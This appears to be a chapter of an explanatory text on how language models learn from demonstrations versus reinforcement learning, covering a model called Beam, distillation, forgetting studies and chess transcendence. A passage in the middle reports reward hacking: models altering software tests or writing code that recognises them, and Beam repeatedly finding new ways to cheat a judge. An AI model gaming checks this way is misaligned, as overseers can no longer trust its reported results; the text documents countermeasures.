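The data in the last row, which includes handwritten examples, teaches the model that it is Beam, an AI assistant from Reflection. This data makes up about one token in 10,000. Reflection used filters to remove many of the faults that a careful human writer would once have avoided. It removed conversations in which the model guessed at information it needed a live source to know, since copying them would teach it to invent facts. It also cut conversations off at the first word-for-word repetition.

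### Why a short stage of copying still matters

The small size of the fine-tuning stage might suggest that Beam could have skipped it, as R1-Zero did. The Reflection team found a reason not to. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally, so demonstrations affect which behaviours it has to work with. In the team's model of this process, the log-odds of a behaviour, which are log(f / (1 − f)) for a behaviour found in a fraction f of answers, change at a rate of roughly

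c × g × f × (1 − f)

Here g is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and c is a constant for the training recipe. If f is zero, it stays at zero, however large the reward would be. If the behaviour is present and g is positive, the behaviour spreads, slowly at first. With g held fixed, the equation implies that a behaviour starting in 10% of answers reaches 50% about 8 times as fast as one starting in 1%, and about 76 times as fast as one starting in 0.1%.

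A few hundred well-chosen examples could therefore greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed. But bad habits in the demonstrations can also spread if they happen to earn more reward. The team measured f and g for several bad habits, such as unnecessary formatting, at the start of training, and used the equation to predict which would become more common and which would disappear. A related equation, whose constant came from a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 training runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results.

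Some effects of demonstrations appeared only during reinforcement learning. The team rewrote the reasoning in its conversational examples to be shorter and less formulaic. This did not change the fine-tuned model's conversation scores, but it made them rise much faster once reinforcement learning began. Judging the demonstrations by the model right after fine-tuning, as the LIMA study did, would have missed this effect.

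### A million tasks with checkable results

Reflection gathered several million reinforcement learning tasks from open collections, outside suppliers and its own generators, and kept nearly a million of the best and hardest. Over four weeks, on about 10,500 processors, Beam made more than 100 million attempts. Half took longer than about 12 minutes, and about 2% took longer than an hour. The agentic expert could reliably solve about 10% of its programming contest problems at the start and about 70% by the end.

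The skills also transferred to other tasks. The expert trained without web search tasks for most of the run, but its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, its success rate rose from 35% to 41% in the last fifth of the run. Scores were still improving when the run ended.

Programs checked the answers to contest problems and most mathematics. A model can pass software tests by altering them or writing code that recognises them, so a second model examined each solution that passed and gave no credit for correctness if it found cheating. Reflection had to keep updating this judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat. Reports and presentations have no tests to pass, so a judge marked them against a rubric, a list of separate, weighted requirements. Beam earned 1 if the total passed a threshold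 and 0 otherwise.

### Nine attributes and five annotators

In conversation, Reflection still used people's judgements as the standard for quality. Every two weeks it took 200 to 300 prompts and showed annotators answers from the latest Beam alongside answers from other models. They said which answer they preferred and rated each one from 1 to 5 on nine attributes:

- safety
- correctness
- following explicit constraints
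- understanding what the user wanted
- coverage
- proactivity
- focus
- clarity
- tone

Five annotators judged each pair, and the final label was the average from the three who agreed most closely. With one pair per prompt, this comes to 1,000 to 1,500 judgements every two weeks, far too few to train a reward model as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Reflection used the labels to calibrate automated judges, which then made the huge number of comparisons needed for training. To build the judge for testing, Reflection tried many versions of the judge's instructions and looked for those that produced verdicts closest to the annotators'. The chosen version agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other.

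Automated judges need fresh human labels because both the model and people's priorities change. When Beam was weak, annotators cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the question. As its answers improved, they cared less about coverage and more about focus. A judge calibrated only on early labels would have kept giving high scores to long, thorough answers after people started finding them tiresome.

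In the first version of this training, scores rose early and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit its reward model, a familiar failure. A later version used a stronger judge, competing answers that were harder to beat, and a penalty for length. Some tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing details, which led it to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too, so Reflection added a penalty for those. When people compared the finished Beam with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, they preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The automated judge had predicted 56.5%.

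### Merging the two experts

To combine the experts, Reflection returned to the model from before either expert's training and fine-tuned it on both sets of demonstrations, plus new examples written by the two finished experts. The merged model came close to the experts but did not fully match both. Reflection then used on-policy distillation, in which the merged model wrote its own answers and one of the experts scored every token.

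The agentic expert scored all the answers on coding, science and web search, and the alignment expert scored all the ordinary conversation. Each scored about half of the answers on following instructions and reading long documents. Beam's last stage of training used no rewards, so it was a form of imitation. The demonstrators were two models that had learned mostly by reinforcement learning, and the merged model broadly matched both.

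### Do other models follow the same pattern?

Two other reports from 2026 describe training stages in a similar order. Yang and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, trained Nemotron-Cascade 2, a much smaller model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The counts they give for each subject in the fine-tuning stage add up to more than 25 million demonstrations, about 2,000 times as many as OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Almost all the answers came from open-weight models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

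| Subject | Demonstrations | Main source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 4.4 million | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Mathematical proofs | 0.8 million | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming | 4.2 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Science | 2.7 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Safety | 4,000 | An earlier NVIDIA collection |

If a programming problem had tests, they kept only solutions that passed; otherwise they generally chose longer solutions, assuming that length meant more thorough analysis. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. For mathematics, the best teacher was the model after fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning. Training on other subjects had slightly weakened the model's mathematics, and distilling from the earlier version raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 89.9 to 92.0. The demonstrations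 clearly did more than set the format, although they built on what the model had learned in pretraining.

In *Motif 3*, the Korean company Motif Technologies (2026) took most of its demonstrations from NVIDIA's published collections, so a model can be trained on answers that a second company's model wrote and a third company published. Motif also trained a preliminary model and found the decisions it tended to get wrong in long tasks. The company then generated similar situations and obtained a corrected action for each. Like DAgger, this supplies examples for the situations a learner's own mistakes lead to. Motif then discarded the preliminary model and trained the pretrained one again with the corrections added to the data.

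Motif trained seven specialist teachers from the resulting model and merged them by on-policy distillation. Six learned by reinforcement learning. The seventh, for software engineering, learned entirely from demonstrations, which were models' attempts that had passed the relevant tests. Motif removed any attempt in which the model had found the real solution online and copied it.

Reinforcement learning is common but not universal. At the company Writer, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) adapted GLM-5.2 for office work without it, as they describe in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*. They fine-tuned the model on a relatively small set of long tasks in which a model had written every step, citing the idea that less is more. They worried that training the model to copy text it would never have written would damage its existing abilities. So they reduced each successful example to an outline of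 its strategy, with the answers and numbers removed, and put the outline in the model's instructions. The model then did the task itself, and they trained it on the attempts that succeeded without copying the outline.

Ordinary log loss pushes up the probability of each demonstrated word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability, so surprising words get the strongest push. Du and colleagues also multiplied each word's loss by p, which makes the push proportional to p × (1 − p). For a word with a probability of 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, while for one with a probability of 0.9 it barely changes. Training then mostly strengthens what the model already tends to do. That is reasonable for a base model that is already good, but it would be a poor way to teach anything really new.

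DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation for its latest small model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company credits essentially all the improvement in this stage of training to better generated tasks and practice environments, and none to new training methods.

Using another company's model as a demonstrator has become a political issue. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

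### What people still supply

Many of the prompts still come from people. Reflection began its practice conversations with messages from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats, because invented prompts tend to be less varied. The company Writer asked its own experts in each subject for tasks.

People's worked solutions are still useful, but developers now often use them to check a model's answers instead of training the model to copy them. Reflection built software tasks from changes that programmers had made to real projects. It restored each project to its earlier state, described the change in words and wrote tests that failed before the programmer's change and passed after it. Beam then had to find its own solution, which could differ from the programmer's. Reflection also used a model to turn explanations from science forums into questions with short answers. For example,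 a request to derive the moment of inertia of a disk became a question asking for the formula, so that a judge could check Beam's answer against the forum replies. At an earlier stage, Beam did train on some human solutions, which came from contests and had been rewritten as tutorials by a model.

Experts also correct what models produce. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes another model, whose reasoning examples came from its predecessor and other open models. Language models and human specialists then checked the examples for factual and logical errors. At Reflection, experts reviewed the automated checks on terminal tasks and pointed out where a judge was checking for the wrong thing.

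More recently, experts have also begun to contribute by writing rubrics. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote rubrics for training an agent. Each item had to make a single claim that someone could check independently, with an explicit standard for passing. A travel expert who might once have written an example itinerary now writes requirements for any itinerary, such as leaving enough time between two trains. This takes much of the same expertise, but the rubric can be used to grade thousands of different attempts, including some better than the expert's own.

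Models have also started to write rubrics. For its generated office tasks, Reflection had an agent write the instructions, the reference documents and the rubric together. Because the agent and its first judge came from the same family of models and might miss the same problems, a model from another family then reviewed the results and rejected more than half.

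## Does imitation generalise worse than reinforcement learning?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. A model that has memorised its examples does well on similar questions but badly when the subject or the rules change. If fine-tuning always had this effect, demonstrations would be a poor way to teach anything beyond the cases they cover.

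Later studies have looked at whether training a model on one subject, such as mathematics, also makes it better at others, such as planning or chemistry (transfer), and whether it makes the model worse at things it could already do (forgetting). For both, the results suggest that the source of the training text matters at least as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

### Copying as reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

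In its basic form, a reinforcement learning step samples an answer y from the model and changes the weights in the direction

reward(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that raises the log probability of y fastest. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same expression, but the reward is always 1 and y comes from the demonstrator. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out two consequences. Reinforcement learning trains only on text that the model already writes, and it can give a bad answer a negative weight, which makes that answer less likely. Fine-tuning does neither.

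A little algebra makes the comparison more exact. On average, fine-tuning changes the weights just as reinforcement learning would if the reward for each of the model's own answers were

demonstrator's probability of y / model's probability of y

Suppose a model solves a problem by its usual method 30% of the time, solves it by a second method 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The demonstrator always uses the second method. Training the model to copy the demonstrator then amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/0.05 = 20 for the second method and zero for everything else, including the model's usual correct solution. If the model used the second method once in a thousand tries, the reward would be 1,000. A long answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the reward for copying it can be enormous. Du and colleagues at Writer cancelled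 this one-over-probability factor token by token, by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness treats the two methods alike. In a simple version, the model samples answers and trains on the correct ones. This scales the two methods' shares up from 30% and 5% to about 86% and 14%, so that they total 100%. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would also always be right, but it would use only the second method and lose the first, which also worked.

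### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when P and Q are identical. The order matters because the average is over P, so the large penalties come from answers that P gives often and Q almost never gives.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out how the two training methods use opposite orders. If the demonstrations come from an ideal policy, fine-tuning minimises KL(ideal‖learner). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimises KL(learner‖ideal), where the ideal policy is the starting model reweighted towards high rewards. For example, suppose the ideal policy gives two good answers equally often and talks nonsense 1% of the time, and the learner can only be one of two imperfect policies:

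| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Nonsense | KL(ideal‖learner) | KL(learner‖ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad learner | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Narrow learner | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning favours the broad learner, which gives both good answers but produces nonsense 40% of the time. The letter-writing model mixed English and French for the same reason. Reinforcement learning favours the narrow learner, which gives one of the good answers but almost never the other.

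This example suggests that reinforcement learning might forget more, since it can drop some of what the ideal policy does. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation that represented the old knowledge and the new task as bell curves. When the learner was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more. By the time the learner had mastered the new task, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.70 with reinforcement learning and 0.64 with fine-tuning.

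The result reversed when the learner had two bell curves, one already close to the old knowledge and one free to move. Reinforcement learning moved the free curve to the new task and left the other mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning saw only examples of the new task, so it also moved probability away from the old curve, and the overlap fell by 0.12. A language model has many separate abilities, so the two-curve version is probably the better comparison. Even in that version, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the learner already did.

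### How much do real models forget?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then gave it six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense and programming. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with fine-tuning, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As the new ability improved, the old ones hardly changed with reinforcement learning but declined with fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities.

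The researchers needed many complete training runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a tiny network that classifies images. They trained it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised pictures of clothes. A curve based on KL(starting model‖trained model), measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

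This would explain the advantage of reinforcement learning if it tends to find solutions near the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. In the example with two methods, that policy uses them 86% and 14% of the time. It diverges from the starting model by 1.05, compared with 3.00 for the perfect copy. The theorem uses KL(trained model‖starting model), which reverses the order used in the best predictor of forgetting. The theorem's version still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting on the digit task.

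Fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples are close to what the model already does. In the digit task, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Penalties for wrong answers did not explain why reinforcement learning protected old abilities. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as one that also penalised wrong ones.

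Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the demonstrations for fine-tuning, and a program removed the incorrect ones. The researchers trained on one task at a time and measured the average loss on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the larger models' results in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

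| Model | New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
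| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning taught both models more about following instructions, but it also made them forget more. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a great deal when fine-tuned on correct answers they had written themselves before training began, so copying a different model does not fully explain the forgetting. On instruction following, the smallest Llama model diverged from its starting point by about 52, compared with 2.6 after reinforcement learning. Models forgot little or nothing when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes much less computation than the constant sampling that reinforcement learning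 requires.

They also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When the same small Llama model was trained on its own old answers about general knowledge, it diverged less than when it was trained on the larger model's answers, but it forgot more. Divergence from the starting model is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not fully explain forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why moving further from the starting model on a new task should damage old abilities.

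### Does fine-tuning transfer as well with as much data?

Comparisons of transfer have often given reinforcement learning more data. The model may try each problem eight times under reinforcement learning, but see only one correct answer per problem under fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the difference in transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other areas, including science, planning and flight booking. The demonstrations came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with reinforcement learning.

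| Training on mathematics | Source of the demonstrations | Average score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one correct answer per problem | Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| | RL-trained copy | 38.7 |
| | 70% RL-trained copy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuning, about 138,000 answers | Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| | RL-trained copy | 43.7 |
| | 90% RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

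Fine-tuning on one answer per problem transferred less well than reinforcement learning, which fits the slogan, but fine-tuning did equally well when it used as many answers as reinforcement learning had. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning, but the standard error of each score was about 0.4, and the researchers did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning again scored almost the same, at 42.6 and 42.5.

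About 98,600 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, and the model learned to copy them in full. Hou and colleagues suggest that most of the steps in a wrong solution are still useful. They asked two language models to check samples of the wrong solutions. One judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones made little difference to the score.

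Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers, with the same amount of computing, gave worse results, so the benefit came from having more distinct answers. Hou and colleagues attribute this benefit to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, such as proof by contradiction or counting the same thing in two ways. One answer per problem from the RL-trained copy covered 101 methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. After training only on answers that used common methods, the model used rare methods successfully 40 times on one large test, compared with 108 times after training on the full range.

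Some of the difference in transfer may come from how the tests are scored. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, although guessing would score about 10%. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could find, which is a real fault but not the same as poor reasoning. MMLU-Pro and a closely related test account for about 6 of the 9 points by which reinforcement learning beat this model on average.

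We can't conclude much about human demonstrations from these results. Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning only when it copied a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. When the answers came only from Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on all 138,000 examples gained 3 points, while reinforcement learning gained 10. Human writing is probably even less like the model's own.

### Rewriting demonstrations for the learner

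Karan, Chen and Du tried fine-tuning on ready-made expert solutions, with poor results. As they report in *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the solutions supplied with MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its accuracy on new problems of the same kind fell from 31.5% to 24.3%. They did not conclude that the solutions were useless. They had the model rewrite them in a form closer to its own writing, as follows:

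1. Show the model the problem and the expert's solution, and have it begin a solution in its own words.
2. Cut this draft at a random point, and have the model write a new continuation, still with the expert's solution in view.
3. Work out how probable the old and new drafts would be if the model could not see the expert's solution.
4. Accept or reject the new draft at random, with a rule that favours the more probable one and corrects for how easily the model produces each draft in step 2.
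5. Do this ten times, extend the draft by another block, and continue until the solution is complete.

This is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the distribution is the model's own, restricted to answers that preserve the content of the expert's solution. Of all the distributions that meet this restriction, it is the closest to the model's own, for the same reason that the 86% and 14% policy was the closest correct one.

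Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 49.5%, compared with 45.7% for reinforcement learning. The table gives the results in chemistry and medicine for a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters. "Older tests" is the average over five tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Training | Chemistry | Older tests after chemistry | Medicine | Older tests after medicine |
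|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| Original expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| Answers rewritten once | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Answers rewritten by repeated sampling | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

In medicine, a single rewrite worked about as well as the whole procedure, and the model still forgot a good deal. In chemistry, the repeated sampling clearly helped. The rewritten data also had to suit the model being trained. Qwen did badly when Karan and colleagues trained it on data they had adapted for another model, Olmo.

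This approach keeps an advantage demonstrations have over reinforcement learning. Even when the model fails at every one of its attempts at a problem, an expert's solution can show it what it was missing. After fine-tuning on rewritten chemistry answers, Olmo solved some problems it had failed in all of many earlier attempts, including one it now got right 67% of the time.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

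If the learner's own way of writing matters, the best model to copy may not be the highest-scoring one. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. Three larger models answered the same questions, and a separate copy of the Qwen model learned from each set of answers. The scores below are percentages on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply rules and facts from a document it has just read. The Qwen model scored 13.7 before this training.

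| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's typical reasoning, in tokens | Student's typical reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student scored the lowest, though only by 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues observe that the students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning more readily than the teachers' skill. Kimi-K3 can reach good answers in relatively few steps, but a smaller model that reasons just as briefly misses things.

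In one test question, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour helping to install a doorbell, and to answer anything personal by gruffly saying it would rather get on with the job. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbour had one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, treated this as a practical question and overlooked the rule. The Qwen teacher's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and followed it. However, this student and its teacher were from the same model family, which may have made the answers easier to learn from, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of length.

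A round of reinforcement learning nearly removed the difference between two of the students. GLM-5.2's student rose to a score of 24.5 and the Qwen teacher's student to 24.6, while reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached 16.9. The choice of teacher may therefore matter less when reinforcement learning follows, at least on the task it trains. The two students' scores still differed widely on a second test, which used context from everyday life.

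The same experiment contains a counterexample to the slogan, because copying transferred to a new kind of problem and reinforcement learning then undid most of the gain. Fine-tuning on questions about documents raised the score of the Qwen teacher's student from 47.4% to 63.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that don't involve reading documents. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered it to 51.8%.

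### Getting a teacher to mark the learner's own answers

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch between teacher and student by having the student write all the training text. It works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token after the student's text so far.
3. Each token receives a penalty of log(student's probability / teacher's probability).
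4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, and the student then writes new answers.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is −0.47, which encourages the student to use that token more. The total penalty, averaged over the student's answers, is KL(student‖teacher), the same order as in reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers uses the opposite order, KL(teacher‖student).

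The method closely resembles DAgger. The situation is the student's unfinished text, including any mistakes. A DAgger expert names one action, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. The student therefore gets feedback on each token, whereas a reward for a correct answer gives it one number for the whole attempt. This makes distillation an efficient way to transfer skills another model already has, such as those of Beam's two experts.

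The teacher is normally a model, because a person could correct a student's draft but could not realistically give probabilities for 300 tokens in a row. The teacher's probabilities may be less reliable when the student has written something the teacher would never write.

Self-distillation gives human experts a way back in. It uses the same model as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a worked solution:

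1. The student receives only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question and an expert's solution, and gives its probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The demonstration affects the student only by changing the probabilities the teacher assigns to words, so the student never copies the expert's words. If the student makes a mistake, a teacher that has seen the solution should give a higher probability to words that correct it.

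Karan and colleagues compared self-distillation with their own method and found mixed results. In chemistry, self-distillation reached 61.8%, the same as fine-tuning on the original expert answers, but the model kept more of its old abilities, averaging 56.8 on the older tests instead of 52.0. In medicine, self-distillation had the highest score on the new task, 46.6%. In mathematics, it reduced accuracy from 31.5% to 26.7%. The small model used for mathematics had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have made poor use of a solution placed in its prompt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rewriting method also relied on the model reading the expert's solution and worked well on the same problems.

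## Can a model outperform the people it imitates?

A model can outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that this is impossible under certain assumptions, then trained a chess program that was better than the players it learned from. The two results are compatible because real systems often don't meet the proof's assumptions.

Suppose k people supply the demonstrations, and each is equally likely to have handled any given situation. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each action its average probability across those people. If the model then acts by drawing from these probabilities, its expected reward R is also the average of theirs:

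R(copy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

The copy's accuracy is an average of its demonstrators' accuracy, so it can't be higher than the best demonstrator's. If a single demonstrator answers correctly 60% of the time, a perfect copy is also right 60% of the time, though it may make its mistakes on different occasions.

A model can outperform the people it imitates if it doesn't draw its actions at random, if the better demonstrators supply more of the examples in the situations they handle well, or if it learns from something besides the demonstrations.

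### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

Psychologists were studying this question long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They had rated 861 patients from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched their ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the weights, so this was a very simple form of behaviour cloning.

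Goldberg then found that the psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the formulas averaged 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologists they copied. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The formulas did better because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, but a weighted sum always gives the same answer. However, a weighted sum can't reproduce any real skill at reading combinations of scores. Goldberg calculated that, for the typical psychologist, departing from the formula lowered the correlation by about 0.072, while insight that the formula missed raised it by about 0.045.

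Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, found the same pattern in a committee that selected graduate students. A linear formula fitted to the committee's judgements predicted the students' later success better than the committee did. But the committee was easy to beat, since even some single variables predicted better, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) note in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that formulas that weight every variable equally also beat intuition. Much of the benefit may therefore come from applying any sensible rule consistently, rather than from capturing how a particular expert weighs the evidence.

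The improvement was also small compared with the gain from learning from actual diagnoses. A simple formula that researchers had derived from those diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the typical copy. A copy can remove the random error from a person's judgements, but it still repeats the mistakes that the person makes every time.

### When many people's mistakes cancel out

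Averaging over people also removes noise. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average did no better, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

Pooling people's answers can make them more accurate. If five people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another, the majority will be right 68% of the time. That is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (0.346), four (0.259) or five (0.078) of them are right. With 101 such people, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

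If the five people all learned from the same faulty textbook and always agree, their majority vote is right only 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. Pooling can even lower accuracy when each person is wrong more often than right. For example, if each is independently right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

A model trained on many people can approximate a majority vote among them when its sampling temperature, τ, is low. This setting controls how random the model's choices are. At τ = 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned. At other temperatures, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model learned probabilities of 60% and 40% for two answers, it gives the first answer 69% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer,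 which is the one most of its demonstrators would have given.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model used only games between players rated below 1,000, and the other two used limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The models' input was the text of each game, with no board or rules, and they received no reward for winning. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

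At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about a 1,500 level. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage over an opponent scores about 95% of the available points. At a temperature of 1, neither model showed this advantage over its demonstrators.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and differ in the occasional blunders they make, because the most common move in a position is then seldom a blunder.

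The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In common positions, the moves were less diverse than in the lower-rated collections, so there may have been fewer individual errors to cancel out. They compared only three collections, though, and could not measure diversity in the middle of most games, where almost every position is unique. They also caution that a model's ability to remove human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

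A vote can succeed even when most voters are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places. They then trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had mistaken beliefs about the rest. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

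### Choosing whose example to follow

People often share misconceptions about subjects outside their own field, so a vote among everyone may fail. But they also tend to write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. If the specialist writes 90% of the text on each subject, a model that simply copies them is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time on both subjects, while each expert averages 70%. The model does better without any change in temperature. The ceiling proof doesn't apply here, because it requires both people to be equally likely to answer every question.

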